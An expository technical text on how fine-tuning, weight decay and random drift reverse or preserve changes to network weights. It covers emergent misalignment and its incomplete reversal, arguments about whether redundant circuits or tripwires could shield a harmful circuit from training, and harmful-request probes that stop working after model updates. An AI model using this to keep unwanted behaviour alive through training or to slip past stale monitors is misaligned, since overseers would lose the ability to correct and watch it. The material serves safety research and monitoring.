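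Some reversals of broad behaviour look very fast. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training it for another 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, cut the rate of such answers to 0.1%. Some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

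In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5 14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. This doesn't show that the GPT-4o result has the same flaw, but a reversal within a few dozen steps is a reason to check for superficial differences between the datasets.

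### Why reversal can be slow or incomplete

Training reverses a change more slowly when the data rarely elicit the changed behaviour. If only one example in 1,000 elicits it, and the curvature on that example is 1, the average curvature is 0.001. At η = 0.01, the half-life under SGD is then about 69,000 steps instead of 69. Adam may slow down much less. With batches of 32, about 3% of batches contain such an example. If the altered weights get no gradient from anything else, Adam's average step is η times the square root of that share, or about 0.18η. If gradients from other examples dominate the rare ones, the slowdown is again close to a factor of 1,000.

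In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when the system prompt resembled the coding data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. The later examples had apparently corrected the behaviour in the situations they covered but left much of it intact elsewhere.

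The push can also fade as the model's outputs improve. With the usual language-model loss, the slope of the loss with respect to a wrong word's score equals the probability the model gives that word. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and SGD adjusts the difference between their scores directly with a learning rate of η = 0.01. Lowering the wrong word's probability from 10% to 5% then takes about 1,100 steps, while lowering it from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 100,000.

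Luo and colleagues isolated this fading push by changing the loss to ignore any wrong word less than about 1/3,000 as probable as the top word. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low level. With the ordinary loss, the deleted rules kept becoming less probable, so the longer the restricted training lasted, the longer the rules took to come back when training on the full grammar resumed.

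At first, most of the suppressed rules still came back faster than a new network could learn them, because the internal representations behind them had survived. The exception was the bottom level, which a new network learns in very few steps. The same pattern appeared in natural language, in a model trained on English and French. Fine-tuning on English alone stopped it from writing French well within 100 steps. When French text returned soon afterward, the model recovered its French immediately, but after much longer English-only training it relearned French far more slowly.

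Bad conditioning also slows the reversal. A region of the loss is badly conditioned when its curvature is much greater in some directions than in others. The learning rate η has to be small enough to avoid divergence in the steepest direction, which makes progress slow in the flattest. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ. If η is 1 divided by the largest curvature, the half-life in the flattest direction is about 0.69κ steps, or 690 when κ is 1,000.

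Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, use this idea to slow relearning. They add up the extra loss over all the steps of relearning and call the total the relearning convergence delay. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that this delay is at most κ times the extra loss at the start. Roughly, if each step removes at least 1/κ of the remaining extra loss, the amounts left shrink at least as fast as a geometric series with that sum. This is only an upper limit, so a large κ allows slow relearning but doesn't guarantee it. The losses of real networks also aren't convex, and they may have directions with no curvature, which would make the limit infinite.

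Adam helps with bad conditioning when the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. It helps less when a flat direction combines many weights that also have steep slopes, because Adam scales each weight's update separately.

Many training runs clip the gradient, scaling it down whenever its length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1 and η = 0.01, an SGD step is never longer than 0.01, so reversing a change of length 1.0 takes at least 100 steps, however steep the loss. Under Adam, clipping every gradient by the same factor makes no difference, because Adam divides the factor out. Clipping does matter under Adam when it shrinks the gradients of some batches much more than others, especially if those are the few batches that oppose the change strongly.

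### The "no slack" argument

Conjecture argues in a post that gradient descent simultaneously corrects every part of a network that contributes to an error, and lists several of these causes as exceptions. The post contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms, which keep any variant that performs better overall, so a harmful part can survive if it comes with a useful one. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, so it can keep the useful part and weaken the harmful one in the same step.

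According to the post, past usefulness doesn't protect a harmful part from training, because each step depends on the current slopes. A tripwire, meaning a mechanism that would cause a huge loss if training altered it, doesn't protect the part either. The slope measures only the immediate effect of a small change, so training would trigger the tripwire and then correct the damage.

This is strong evidence for the direction of training, but not for its speed or end point. In the toy network, correcting all four weights together restored the output quickly but left most of the edit to w₁ in place. The claim that past steps don't count also needs qualifying for Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. With Adam's usual settings, one gradient 100 times the normal size makes a weight's next steps about three times smaller, and the effect takes on the order of a thousand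 steps to fade.

Conjecture lists gradient clipping, badly conditioned regions and batch averaging among its exceptions. Badly conditioned regions protect a change from reversal, but better preconditioners, which rescale steps to even out the curvature, would remove that protection. Batch averaging could protect a change whose gradients cancel within each batch.

Another exception is a stop-gradient, where the software deliberately passes no slope back to earlier parts of the network. Some operations also pass back no slope because their output changes in jumps. The post limits its claim to fixed data because in reinforcement learning, for example, a circuit could influence future training data in ways that preserve it. Engineers can look for most of these weak points by checking the architecture, logging clipped gradients and estimating curvature. Conjecture considers cancellation within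 batches the hard one to detect.

Redundancy might also keep training from reversing a change. If two copies of a circuit can each produce the unwanted output alone, altering a single weight in one copy doesn't affect the output, so the slope of the loss should be close to zero for every weight. One rebuttal is that gradient descent moves all the weights together, so a circuit that survives changes to one weight at a time may not survive training.

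There is also a short proof. Let C(a, b) be the network's output when the copies produce a and b. Both copies are protected whenever they agree only if C has zero slope in a and in b at every point where a = b. But then changing a and b together while keeping them equal never changes C, so the value the copies agree on can't control the output.

If the output is instead the average of n identical copies, each copy gets 1/n of the slope. SGD then takes n times as long to correct the output, but Adam takes about as long as before because it rescales the smaller slopes.

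The proof rules out protection that holds at every value, but not protection on a plateau. If the output is a + b, capped at 1, and each copy produces 1, small changes to either or both don't affect the output. The copies could stay there even if the output raises the loss, because the loss has no slope there. They would lose this protection if something other than the loss, such as weight decay, shrank them until a + b fell below 1.

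## Calculating what weight decay removes

To calculate what weight decay removes from an unrewarded change, take two copies of a network, one with a change of size δ in some weight and one without. An AdamW step multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ and then adds an update that depends on the data. If the change has no effect on the gradients, both copies get the same update, which cancels when we subtract one weight from the other. What remains of the difference is (1 − ηλ)δ. After T steps, the surviving fraction is

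(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ) ≈ e^(−λ × the sum of the learning rates),

where η₁ is the learning rate at step 1, and so on. With a constant learning rate, this is e^(−ηλT).

In the running example, ηλ is 0.00003 and T is 10,000, so weight decay leaves e^(−0.3), or 74%, of the change and removes 26%. The half-life is 0.69/(ηλ), or about 23,000 steps.

Weight decay removes almost nothing during a short fine-tuning run. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, it removes 0.01% in 1,000 steps, and the half-life is about 6.9 million steps. Even the running example's much stronger settings would remove only 3% in 1,000 steps. Weight decay is therefore very unlikely to explain why the models that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples stopped refusing harmful requests.

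The calculation has to use the shrinkage that the software applies. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, note that major libraries shrink weights by ηλ, which differs from the form in the original AdamW paper, so the same λ can produce different amounts of shrinkage. Frozen weights don't decay at all. Rounding can also stop the shrinkage if a run keeps its only copy of the weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Neighbouring values in that format differ by at least 0.4%, so a shrinkage of 0.003% per step leaves the stored weight unchanged. Many runs avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy.

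### Tokens that never appear in training

Language models provide a natural test of the formula. They split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and look up an input vector for each token in a table of weights. Developers fix the list of tokens before training, often using text other than the training data, so some tokens never appear in that data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that when a model has separate tables for inputs and outputs, only weight decay can change these tokens' input vectors, and it shrinks them toward zero.

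Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They trained small models for 3,000 steps with η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1, on data that left out 500 of the 4,096 tokens. The formula predicts that the missing tokens' input vectors will shrink to 41% of their original length, and the measurements matched this prediction to five significant digits. When they turned off weight decay for the embedding table, the vectors kept their original length.

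The formula also works over a full pretraining run. The open model OLMoE-1B-7B trained for about 1.22 million steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and λ = 0.1. λ times the sum of the learning rates over the run is 26 or 27, so weight decay would shrink an untouched vector to between 2 and 5 trillionths of its original length. Liu and colleagues found 251 almost-zero input vectors in the released model, and 250 of them had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths. None of the 251 tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Every token that did appear had an input vector with a length between 0.11 and 0.60.

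Each token also has an output vector, which the model uses to score it as a possible next token. An unseen token is never the correct answer, so the loss gradient pushes its score down at every step. A change that raised this score would be penalized, whereas a change to the same token's input vector is unrewarded. The output vectors therefore don't vanish. Among 979 tokens with almost-zero input vectors, 92% had output vectors longer than 0.3 times their model's median.

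Some models use a single table for both input and output vectors, and the gradient on the output side keeps the shared vectors at a normal length. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 published models and found usable tokens with almost-zero input vectors in 67 of the 190 models with separate tables and in none of the 101 with a shared one.

Weight decay can still erase the differences between unseen tokens' output vectors. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that each step of SGD with weight decay multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

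1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where r is the greatest possible length of the activity vector entering the output layer, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. As the model learns never to predict these tokens, p approaches zero and the expression becomes the ordinary decay factor, 1 − ηλ. The loss keeps both scores low but is almost indifferent to how the two vectors differ.

In experiments with AdamW, the vectors of 100 withheld tokens also became very similar to one another, and stronger decay made them more so. Some of this convergence happened even without weight decay (λ = 0), so decay wasn't the only cause. Lazić and colleagues saw the same pattern in the 99 tokens that Google's Gemma 3 models reserve for later use, and found that these vectors make a poor starting point for fine-tuning.

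### Weights as a moving average of updates

Weight decay shrinks the contribution of every past update, deliberate or not. Wang and Aitchison show that the weights AdamW produces are a moving average of past updates, in which an update made n steps ago counts e^(−ηλn) times as much as a new one. The average has a timescale of about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10 million steps in the short fine-tuning run and 33,000 in the running example. In the latter, an update 33,000 steps old counts 37% as much as a new one, and an update 100,000 steps old counts 5% as much.

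In this picture, an edit is one large update that never recurs, while training keeps renewing any change the data support. In the running example, updates totaling 0.0003, or one learning rate, every 1,000 steps would replace what decay removes from an altered weight. A change that the data support even slightly can therefore last indefinitely.

If λ were 1 instead of 0.1, the same change would need that push every 100 steps. This may help explain why, in *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024), raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the loss on rare tokens and made the model learn them more slowly, but left common tokens largely unaffected. The average training loss barely changed, so someone watching only the average would have missed the effect on rare tokens.

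Most training runs vary the learning rate, usually raising it briefly and then lowering it. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Straight to Zero* that an old update's share of the final weights depends on the whole schedule, not just the learning rate at one moment. For an existing change, multiplying the average learning rate by λ and the number of remaining steps is usually accurate enough.

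If the running example's learning rate fell linearly from 0.0003 to zero, its average would be half as high, and decay would remove 14% of the change instead of 26%. Most of the shrinkage would also come early. A change made halfway through this run would lose only 3.7% by the end.

| Setting | Steps | λ × sum of learning rates | Lost to decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning run | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
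| Running example, falling η, change made halfway | 5,000 | 0.0375 | 3.7% |
| Running example, falling η | 10,000 | 0.15 | 14% |
| Running example, constant η | 10,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Small models with 500 missing tokens | 3,000 | 0.9 | 59% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B pretraining | 1.22 million | 26–27 | Almost everything |

A longer run doesn't always decay the weights more, because developers may choose a smaller λ for it. Wang and Aitchison found that the best memory stayed roughly constant when measured in passes through the dataset. With ten times as much data and the same batch size, the best λ would therefore be about a tenth as large. A change made at the start would then lose about the same fraction by the end of either run.

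The fraction removed per step can also fall during training, which makes the memory longer over time. Everett and Qiu (2026) tested such schedules in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*. They call the fraction αₜ, and the same calculation works with αₜ in place of ηλ for any optimizer that applies weight decay separately, including Muon. For example, if αₜ were 2/t, the fraction surviving from step t₁ to step t₂ would be about (t₁/t₂)². A change made at step 10,000 would shrink to a quarter of its size by step 20,000, while one made at step 100,000 would take until step 200,000 to shrink as much.

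### Forgotten test questions

The formula describes weights, but the behaviour that depends on them may fade at a different rate. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rates in a study of whether a language model exposed to test questions during training still benefits from them at the end.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 124 million weights and mixed questions from seven standard tests into the training data between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Each question appeared between 4 and 144 times and never again. They compared the model's results on these questions with its results on questions it had not been trained on, after filtering out near-duplicates. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the questions it had been trained on, at every level of repetition. After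 about 12.5 billion, the advantage was gone, even for questions that had appeared 144 times.

To measure the effect of weight decay, Bordt and colleagues resumed training from just after the model had seen the test questions, using four values of λ. Stronger decay caused faster forgetting. They tracked the forgetting for 62,500 steps at λ = 0.1, the weakest setting, but for only 120 steps at the strongest. In all four cases, the gap in loss between seen and unseen questions closed faster than the decay formula predicts. Without weight decay, the model still forgot a great deal, though somewhat more slowly, and it kept a statistically significant advantage on the seen questions after 12.5 billion tokens.

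As long as new data keep arriving, weight decay seems to set a minimum rate of forgetting, and something else, probably interference, adds to it. Part of the extra speed may arise only because a change's effect on the output can shrink faster than the weights do. If the change depends on weights in two successive layers and decay reduces both sets to 74% of their size, the effect on the output can fall to 55%. But this can't explain why the model forgot without any weight decay.

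When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of supplying new text, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. Weight decay must still have been shrinking the original updates, which suggests that later updates preserved some of their effect. Bordt and colleagues note that an early example can influence the final weights by changing the path of training, even after its direct contribution has decayed. The minimum rate therefore applies to the contribution of the original updates, and the behaviour they produced can last longer than that contribution.

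The timing of the questions also mattered in a separate set of runs, which scattered questions throughout training. Models did best on questions whose repetitions were spread most evenly, even compared with questions concentrated near the end. Based on the moving average, one would expect models to remember the most recent questions best.

The researchers then tried larger models, OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B. They took OLMo-7B at step 300,000 of its pretraining, showed it every question from four tests four times, and resumed normal training. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but it lost 87% of that gain after 25,000 steps. No significant advantage remained on two of the tests, and the advantage on the other two was about 2 points. OLMo-1B lost 96% of a 15-point gain in roughly 3,500 steps.

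For comparison, weight decay at the running example's settings would remove 53% of a change in 25,000 steps and only 10% in 3,500. The two models' forgetting curves lined up when the researchers stretched the smaller model's curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the models' sizes. Model size doesn't appear in the decay formula, so this pattern also suggests that something besides weight decay contributed to the forgetting.

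Bordt and colleagues also proved that the surviving fraction is at most ε once the number of steps reaches ln(1/ε)/(ηλ), where η is the average learning rate. In the running example, a change shrinks to 1% of its original size after about 154,000 steps. They then applied the calculation to training runs they couldn't afford to repeat.

By the end of OLMo-7B's pretraining, updates from the first 40% of the run had decayed to almost nothing. For Llama 3 405B, the same was true of the first 10%, assuming λ was 0.1. The researchers conclude that these models have probably forgotten the data from those stages. This is plausible for individual examples, but general knowledge from the same period could survive if later data supported it too.

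All these results come from pretraining with exact copies of test questions, in models of up to about 7 billion weights. The researchers warn that models may forget random strings or unique identifiers at a different rate.

### Why shrinking may not undo a change

Weight decay pulls a changed weight toward zero, which may not be its old value. Suppose someone raises w₁ in the toy network from 1 to 1.2, and the only training example is x = −1, so only decay updates w₁. With ηλ = 0.00003, w₁ passes its old value after about 6,100 steps and keeps falling, reaching 0.89 after 10,000. If the edit had instead lowered w₁ to 0.8, decay would have moved it further from its old value from the first step. The formula holds in both cases because it compares the edited network with an unedited copy whose w₁ is also shrinking.

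If training keeps renewing the original part of a weight, decay removes only the change, and the weight returns to its old value. This is probably more typical of ROME's edits, because the model uses the edited matrix all the time.

Weight decay has no effect on weights that an edit has set to zero, so it can't bring back knowledge that an unlearning method such as FRP has deleted this way. Only updates from the data can rebuild that knowledge.

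Normalization layers, which rescale a network's activity to a standard size, can cancel the shrinkage. If every weight in a matrix shrinks by 26% and its output goes straight into such a layer, the layer scales the activity back up and the network behaves as before. A change of length 1 in a matrix of length 10 is still a tenth of the matrix after both shrink by 26%, so it keeps its effect. But if updates from the data keep the matrix at length 10, the change falls to 7.4% of it and its effect fades. In language models the cancellation is usually partial, because they add most matrices' outputs to the rest of the residual stream before normalizing it.

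Weight decay can also affect a change indirectly, by strengthening the other forces that act on it. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that its main role in language-model training is to modify the effective learning rate. An update of a given size has a larger relative effect on smaller weights. If the weights before a normalization layer are at 74% of their original size, an Adam step of the same size has about 1.35 times the relative effect. The change may then be more exposed to random drift and interference, even though the normalization layer keeps the shrinkage from affecting its output.

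Normalization layers can't restore a vector that is almost zero. To avoid dividing by zero, they add a small constant, such as 10⁻⁶, to the average square of the activity before taking the square root. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, they can enlarge the activity at most 1,000 times, which is far too little for the decayed token vectors.

A transformer can usually process a token whose input vector is almost zero, because attention brings in normal-sized activity from earlier tokens. But Liu and colleagues found that in some newer architectures, a single such token could enlarge the gradient for its input vector by more than 30 orders of magnitude. The decay was harmless as long as the data left those tokens out. When Liu and colleagues trained one of these newer models, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, on Telugu text that used the tokens, the numbers overflowed and the software discarded the batch's gradients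 on about 20% of steps.

### Favouring smaller weights

If several sets of weights fit the data equally well, weight decay favours the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose a network outputs ax₁ + bx₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a correct output of 2. The weights a = 2 and b = 0 fit perfectly, and so do a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, but the sum of squares is 4 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

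If training starts from a = 2 and b = 0, each decay step lowers the output slightly. Under SGD, the loss gradient then restores it by adding twice as much to b as to a. The network gradually approaches the solution with smaller weights, where b contributes 1.6 of the output of 2. The remaining distance to that solution shrinks with the usual half-life, 0.69/(ηλ), so a short fine-tuning run leaves little time for this shift.

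*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the same preference to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that also works on new ones. The researchers trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Memorising and following the rule both give perfect accuracy on the training examples. They call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces equally strong outputs with smaller weights. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while the rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Above a critical number of examples, the rule is more efficient, so weight decay strengthens it at the expense of memorisation.

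The theory predicts that the process can also reverse. Varma and colleagues took a network that had learned the rule and continued training it on a small subset of the same examples. When the subset was well below the critical size, accuracy on the other examples fell from 100% to almost zero. Memorising had become more efficient than using the rule, even though no new example contradicted the rule. The final accuracy depended on the size of the subset and hardly at all on the strength of the weight decay.

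The decay formula can therefore poorly predict what finally happens to a redundant change. A more efficient alternative may replace the change completely, or the change may grow if it is itself the more efficient solution. Training can also end with a mixture of the two. In 200 runs with datasets slightly above the estimated critical size, at least six ended with accuracy clearly between failure and success.

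Grokking also occurs without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. Their evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks, so it doesn't establish that weight decay would simplify something as complicated as a goal.

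## Estimating random drift

Random drift has no fixed direction, so we can predict its typical size but not where it will take a particular weight. It affects balanced changes but not silent ones, which get no push from any example.

Suppose that Adam moves a weight by η at every step, and that each step is equally likely to go up or down. After two steps, the weight is either 2η from its starting point or back where it began, so the average squared distance is 2η². Every further step adds another η² on average. After T steps, the typical distance (the square root of the average squared distance) is

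η√T.

In the running example, drift moves each weight by about 0.0003 × √10,000 = 0.03. The edit changed each weight by 0.01, so drift moves a weight about three times as far as the edit did.

Momentum makes little difference to this estimate. It shrinks noisy steps to about 0.23η but also makes successive steps tend to point the same way. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, calculate that each gradient's contributions to later steps add up to about η, so η√T holds over a long run. If the learning rate varies, the estimate becomes the square root of the sum of each step's squared learning rate. For a linear fall from 0.0003 to zero over 10,000 steps, this gives 0.017.

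Real weights drift somewhat less than this estimate. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, measured one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code language model trained at the same learning rate as the running example. Over 1,000 steps, the layer's weights moved 0.51 to 0.67 times as far as η√T. Over 20,000–30,000 steps, the ratio was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late, so successive steps increasingly cancelled out. At those ratios, the weights in the running example would drift by about 0.01 to 0.02 each.

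The loss can also stop random drift. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) tracks weights under evolution strategies, a training method that tries random changes and moves toward those that score well. The large weight matrices of a Llama and a Qwen model followed the random-walk prediction for the whole run, but the multipliers in their normalization layers moved quickly at first and then stopped, as expected if the loss confined them.

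### Why drift need not destroy a change

The edit in the running example altered 10,000 weights and has a length of 1.0. Drift moves each of those weights by about 0.03, some further in the direction the edit took them and others back, and these movements largely cancel. The total drift along any one direction, including that of the edit, is therefore only about 0.03. After 10,000 steps, the component along the edit is 1.0, give or take 0.03, ignoring weight decay.

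The movement in all the other directions has a total length of √10,000 × 0.03 = 3.0. The edited weights therefore end up √(1.0² + 3.0²) ≈ 3.16 from where they were before the edit, and the cosine between the original change and this displacement is 1.0/3.16 ≈ 0.32. Almost all of the original change is still there, although someone who looked only at the cosine would think most of it had gone.

The measurement should be the component along the original change, divided by the change's original length. Subtracting the weights of an unedited copy, as with the opposing alignment, removes the drift that the edited and unedited copies share.

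A change to a single weight is not protected in this way. If the edit had raised one weight by 0.01, a typical drift of 0.03 would be three times as large, and the weight would have a 37% chance of ending up below its old value. Raising more weights by 0.01 each makes the edit longer without increasing the typical drift along it, and the two are equal at nine weights.

This calculation assumes that noise moves the weights independently, which may be wrong for a balanced change. Examples that favour the change may push all its weights one way, and examples that oppose it may push them all back. If all the noise lay along the change, the drift along it would be 3.0 instead of 0.03, enough to erase or reverse the edit. In Xu's model, the cosines between single-batch gradients and the direction of training were about 20 times larger than chance. The same ratio would make the drift along our edit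 about 0.6.

Measuring the drift is therefore safer than assuming its size. An engineer can track the component along the change for the first 1,000 steps, remove any steady trend, and scale what remains by the square root of the number of steps. If the random drift is 0.02 over 1,000 steps, it should be about 0.06 over 10,000.

Weight decay limits how far drift can go. Each step adds η² to the average squared distance, while decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. The two balance when the typical distance per weight is

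√(η/2λ),

which is 0.039 in the running example. After 10,000 steps, decay has reduced the drift only from 0.030 to 0.026. But the drift then levels off while the edit keeps shrinking. After about 110,000 steps, the edit's length would also be down to 0.039, and it would be hard to tell from the drift along its own direction.

The cap is only a rough guide. Kosson and colleagues found that their formulas predicted the behaviour of a variety of networks well, but *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) points out that this kind of model assumes gradients are uncorrelated over time and doesn't accurately predict the size of weights in practice. The cap is about 0.71 × √(η/λ), whereas *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure of weight size, reports multipliers of about 0.22 for a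 Pythia model and 1.51 for a run with strong decay.

### Drift among equally good solutions

A network's weights keep moving after its performance has stopped improving. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) describes this in image classifiers, where the distance travelled keeps growing as a power of the number of updates. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, measured how far the weights and outputs of five Pythia language models, ranging from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights, moved between training steps 120,000 and 130,000. The squared distance in the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. The corresponding measure for the outputs grew far more slowly, increasing by 11% to 26%, depending on the model, when the number of steps doubled.

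Neuroscientists use the term "representational drift" when the neurons that respond to something gradually change while an animal's behaviour stays the same. To explain how learning could cause this, *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Rotating the hidden activity and adjusting the output weights to match leaves the loss unchanged, so the network has a continuous set of equally good solutions. When noise moves the weights off this set, the loss rises and the gradient pulls them back, but nothing corrects movement along the set.

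In this network, noise can't push directly along the set of solutions, because no single example has a slope in that direction. It has to knock the weights off the set first, and only then can the next examples carry them sideways. This makes the drift slow and very sensitive to the learning rate. If γ is the strength of an L2 penalty in the loss and the inputs are random with n dimensions, half the average squared angle by which a representation rotates per step is

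η³γ⁴(n − 1)(n + 2) / (16(1 − γ)).

Halving the learning rate therefore makes the squared rotation grow eight times more slowly, compared with four times for the squared distance in the simple random walk. With n = 10, γ = 0.04 and η = 0.005, which Pashakhanloo and Koulakov used in their simulations, a rotation of about 57 degrees would take roughly 200 billion steps. The theory closely matched more than 10,000 simulated runs, but it describes plain SGD. Adam may cause much faster drift because it can push directly along a set of equivalent solutions, as it did with the 1% rescaling of the toy network.

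Inputs that a network has learned to ignore can also cause drift. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks that pass on the main directions of variation in their inputs and suppress the rest. Once such a network has learned its task, an example causes an update only if it contains both a relevant and an irrelevant part. For a one-layer network with m relevant dimensions and n − m irrelevant ones, the drift rate is approximately

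η³v²(m − 1)(n − m) / 8,

where v is the variance of each irrelevant dimension, and is small compared with 1, the variance of the relevant ones. Doubling v quadruples the drift. In simulations with 30 relevant dimensions, representations changed faster with 50 irrelevant dimensions than with 20. Two-layer networks trained with SGD showed a similar dependence. Noise can therefore reach a change from material that has nothing to do with it, as long as that material appears in the same examples.

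Not everything found in these small networks holds in large ones. In the 2023 analysis, representations of frequent inputs drift more slowly. If one input makes up half of the examples, its representation should drift a little under half as fast as the others. Wilam looked for this effect in OpenCoder but found almost no relationship between how often a piece of code appears and how fast the neurons that respond to it change.

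Those neurons did keep changing, however. Wilam followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", through two trillion tokens of training. For each element, the "carriers" were the 5% of neurons that responded to it most strongly. For 16 of the elements, Wilam could measure the model's loss on the tokens that Python's grammar requires, and this loss levelled off within the first 4% of training. The set of carriers was still changing at the end of training for all 169 elements.

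Removing the current carriers at the end of training raised this loss by 0.40 more than removing random neurons did. Removing the neurons that had been carriers at the 4% mark raised it by 0.14 more, which was too little to distinguish them from random neurons. Of these old carriers, 14% were still in the current set. The turnover wasn't completely random, since 57% of the neurons that left a set later returned to it, compared with 17% of similar neurons that had also been outside it.

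The change is probably not all random drift, because training continued on new text and the model came to depend more on the current carriers. But in the layer Wilam measured, the carriers' weights moved almost exactly as far as those of randomly chosen neurons, so training doesn't seem to have held them in place or changed them more than others.

### Drift toward flatter and sparser solutions

Noise can also push weights in a consistent direction. Suppose the loss is ½a²b², where a and b are weights. When b is zero, the loss is zero whatever a is, so doubling a is an unrewarded change. But noise keeps moving b away from zero. The slope of the loss with respect to a is then ab², so gradient descent moves a toward zero whether b is positive or negative.

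If a is 1, b is typically about 0.1 and η is 0.01, SGD takes about 69 steps to halve b but about 6,900 to halve a. The curvature in b is a², so as a shrinks, the network slowly moves to a flatter region of the loss, where noise does less harm.

Simulations of small networks show a similar slow stage. When researchers added noise to the weights and continued training long after the loss had levelled off, more and more hidden units became inactive, and the rest responded more selectively. This took orders of magnitude longer than learning the task. Small changes to an inactive unit's weights don't affect the output, so the loss is flatter when fewer units are active. When the noise was instead random errors in the training answers, activity still became sparser, but fewer units became inactive.

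Braun and colleagues proved a related result for two-layer linear networks. Among solutions that fit the data equally well, those that best tolerate random noise in the weights have the smallest combination of squared hidden activity and squared output weights. The proof doesn't show that training reaches these solutions, but it suggests that noise might lead training toward them. If so, an unrewarded change that adds hidden activity could slowly shrink even without weight decay.

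There is less evidence for directed drift in language models. Wilam cites earlier work on Pythia in which the circuit for subject-verb agreement shrank from hundreds of neurons to a few dozen. OpenCoder drifted in one clear direction, toward representing a keyword's role rather than its exact token. The keyword "for" is a different token when the line is indented. At the first checkpoint, the two tokens' sets of carriers had 44% of the maximum overlap that Wilam's method could detect, and by the end they had 59%. Overlap also increased for the other 11 keywords with a separate indented token.

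### Probes that go stale

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, for example to detect harmful requests. A steering direction is a pattern that engineers add to the activity to alter the network's behaviour. Engineers usually keep both fixed after finding them, so both can become unreliable if the network's representations change.

Braun and colleagues moved a linear network at random among equally good solutions. A linear decoder fitted to the original hidden activity quickly became inaccurate, although the network's output never changed. So if an old probe no longer detects an edited fact or goal after further training, the edit may be gone, or the model may now represent it differently. Fitting a new probe can help distinguish these cases.

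In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested fixed probes on updated versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests that a model should refuse. Duan scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, or with a related method, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely but is meant to preserve the outputs, AUC fell that much in only 1% to 3% of tests.

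In most cases the updated models still contained the information. New probes fitted to these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activity back to the old. With this map, the original probes worked again in all 111 cases that needed repair. Random drift may have caused little of the damage, since the fine-tuning objective also changes representations. For instance, probes for personal information failed most often, and some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information.

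A large movement doesn't always break a probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models built from the same bases. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC on the main test changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. A linear probe is affected only by movement along the direction it reads. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in accuracy, so testing the probe on labelled examples is more informative than measuring the angle.

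AUC can also miss a practical failure, because it does not depend on the threshold at which a probe flags a prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the models. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 main comparisons. In all nine comparisons from the first phase, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target.

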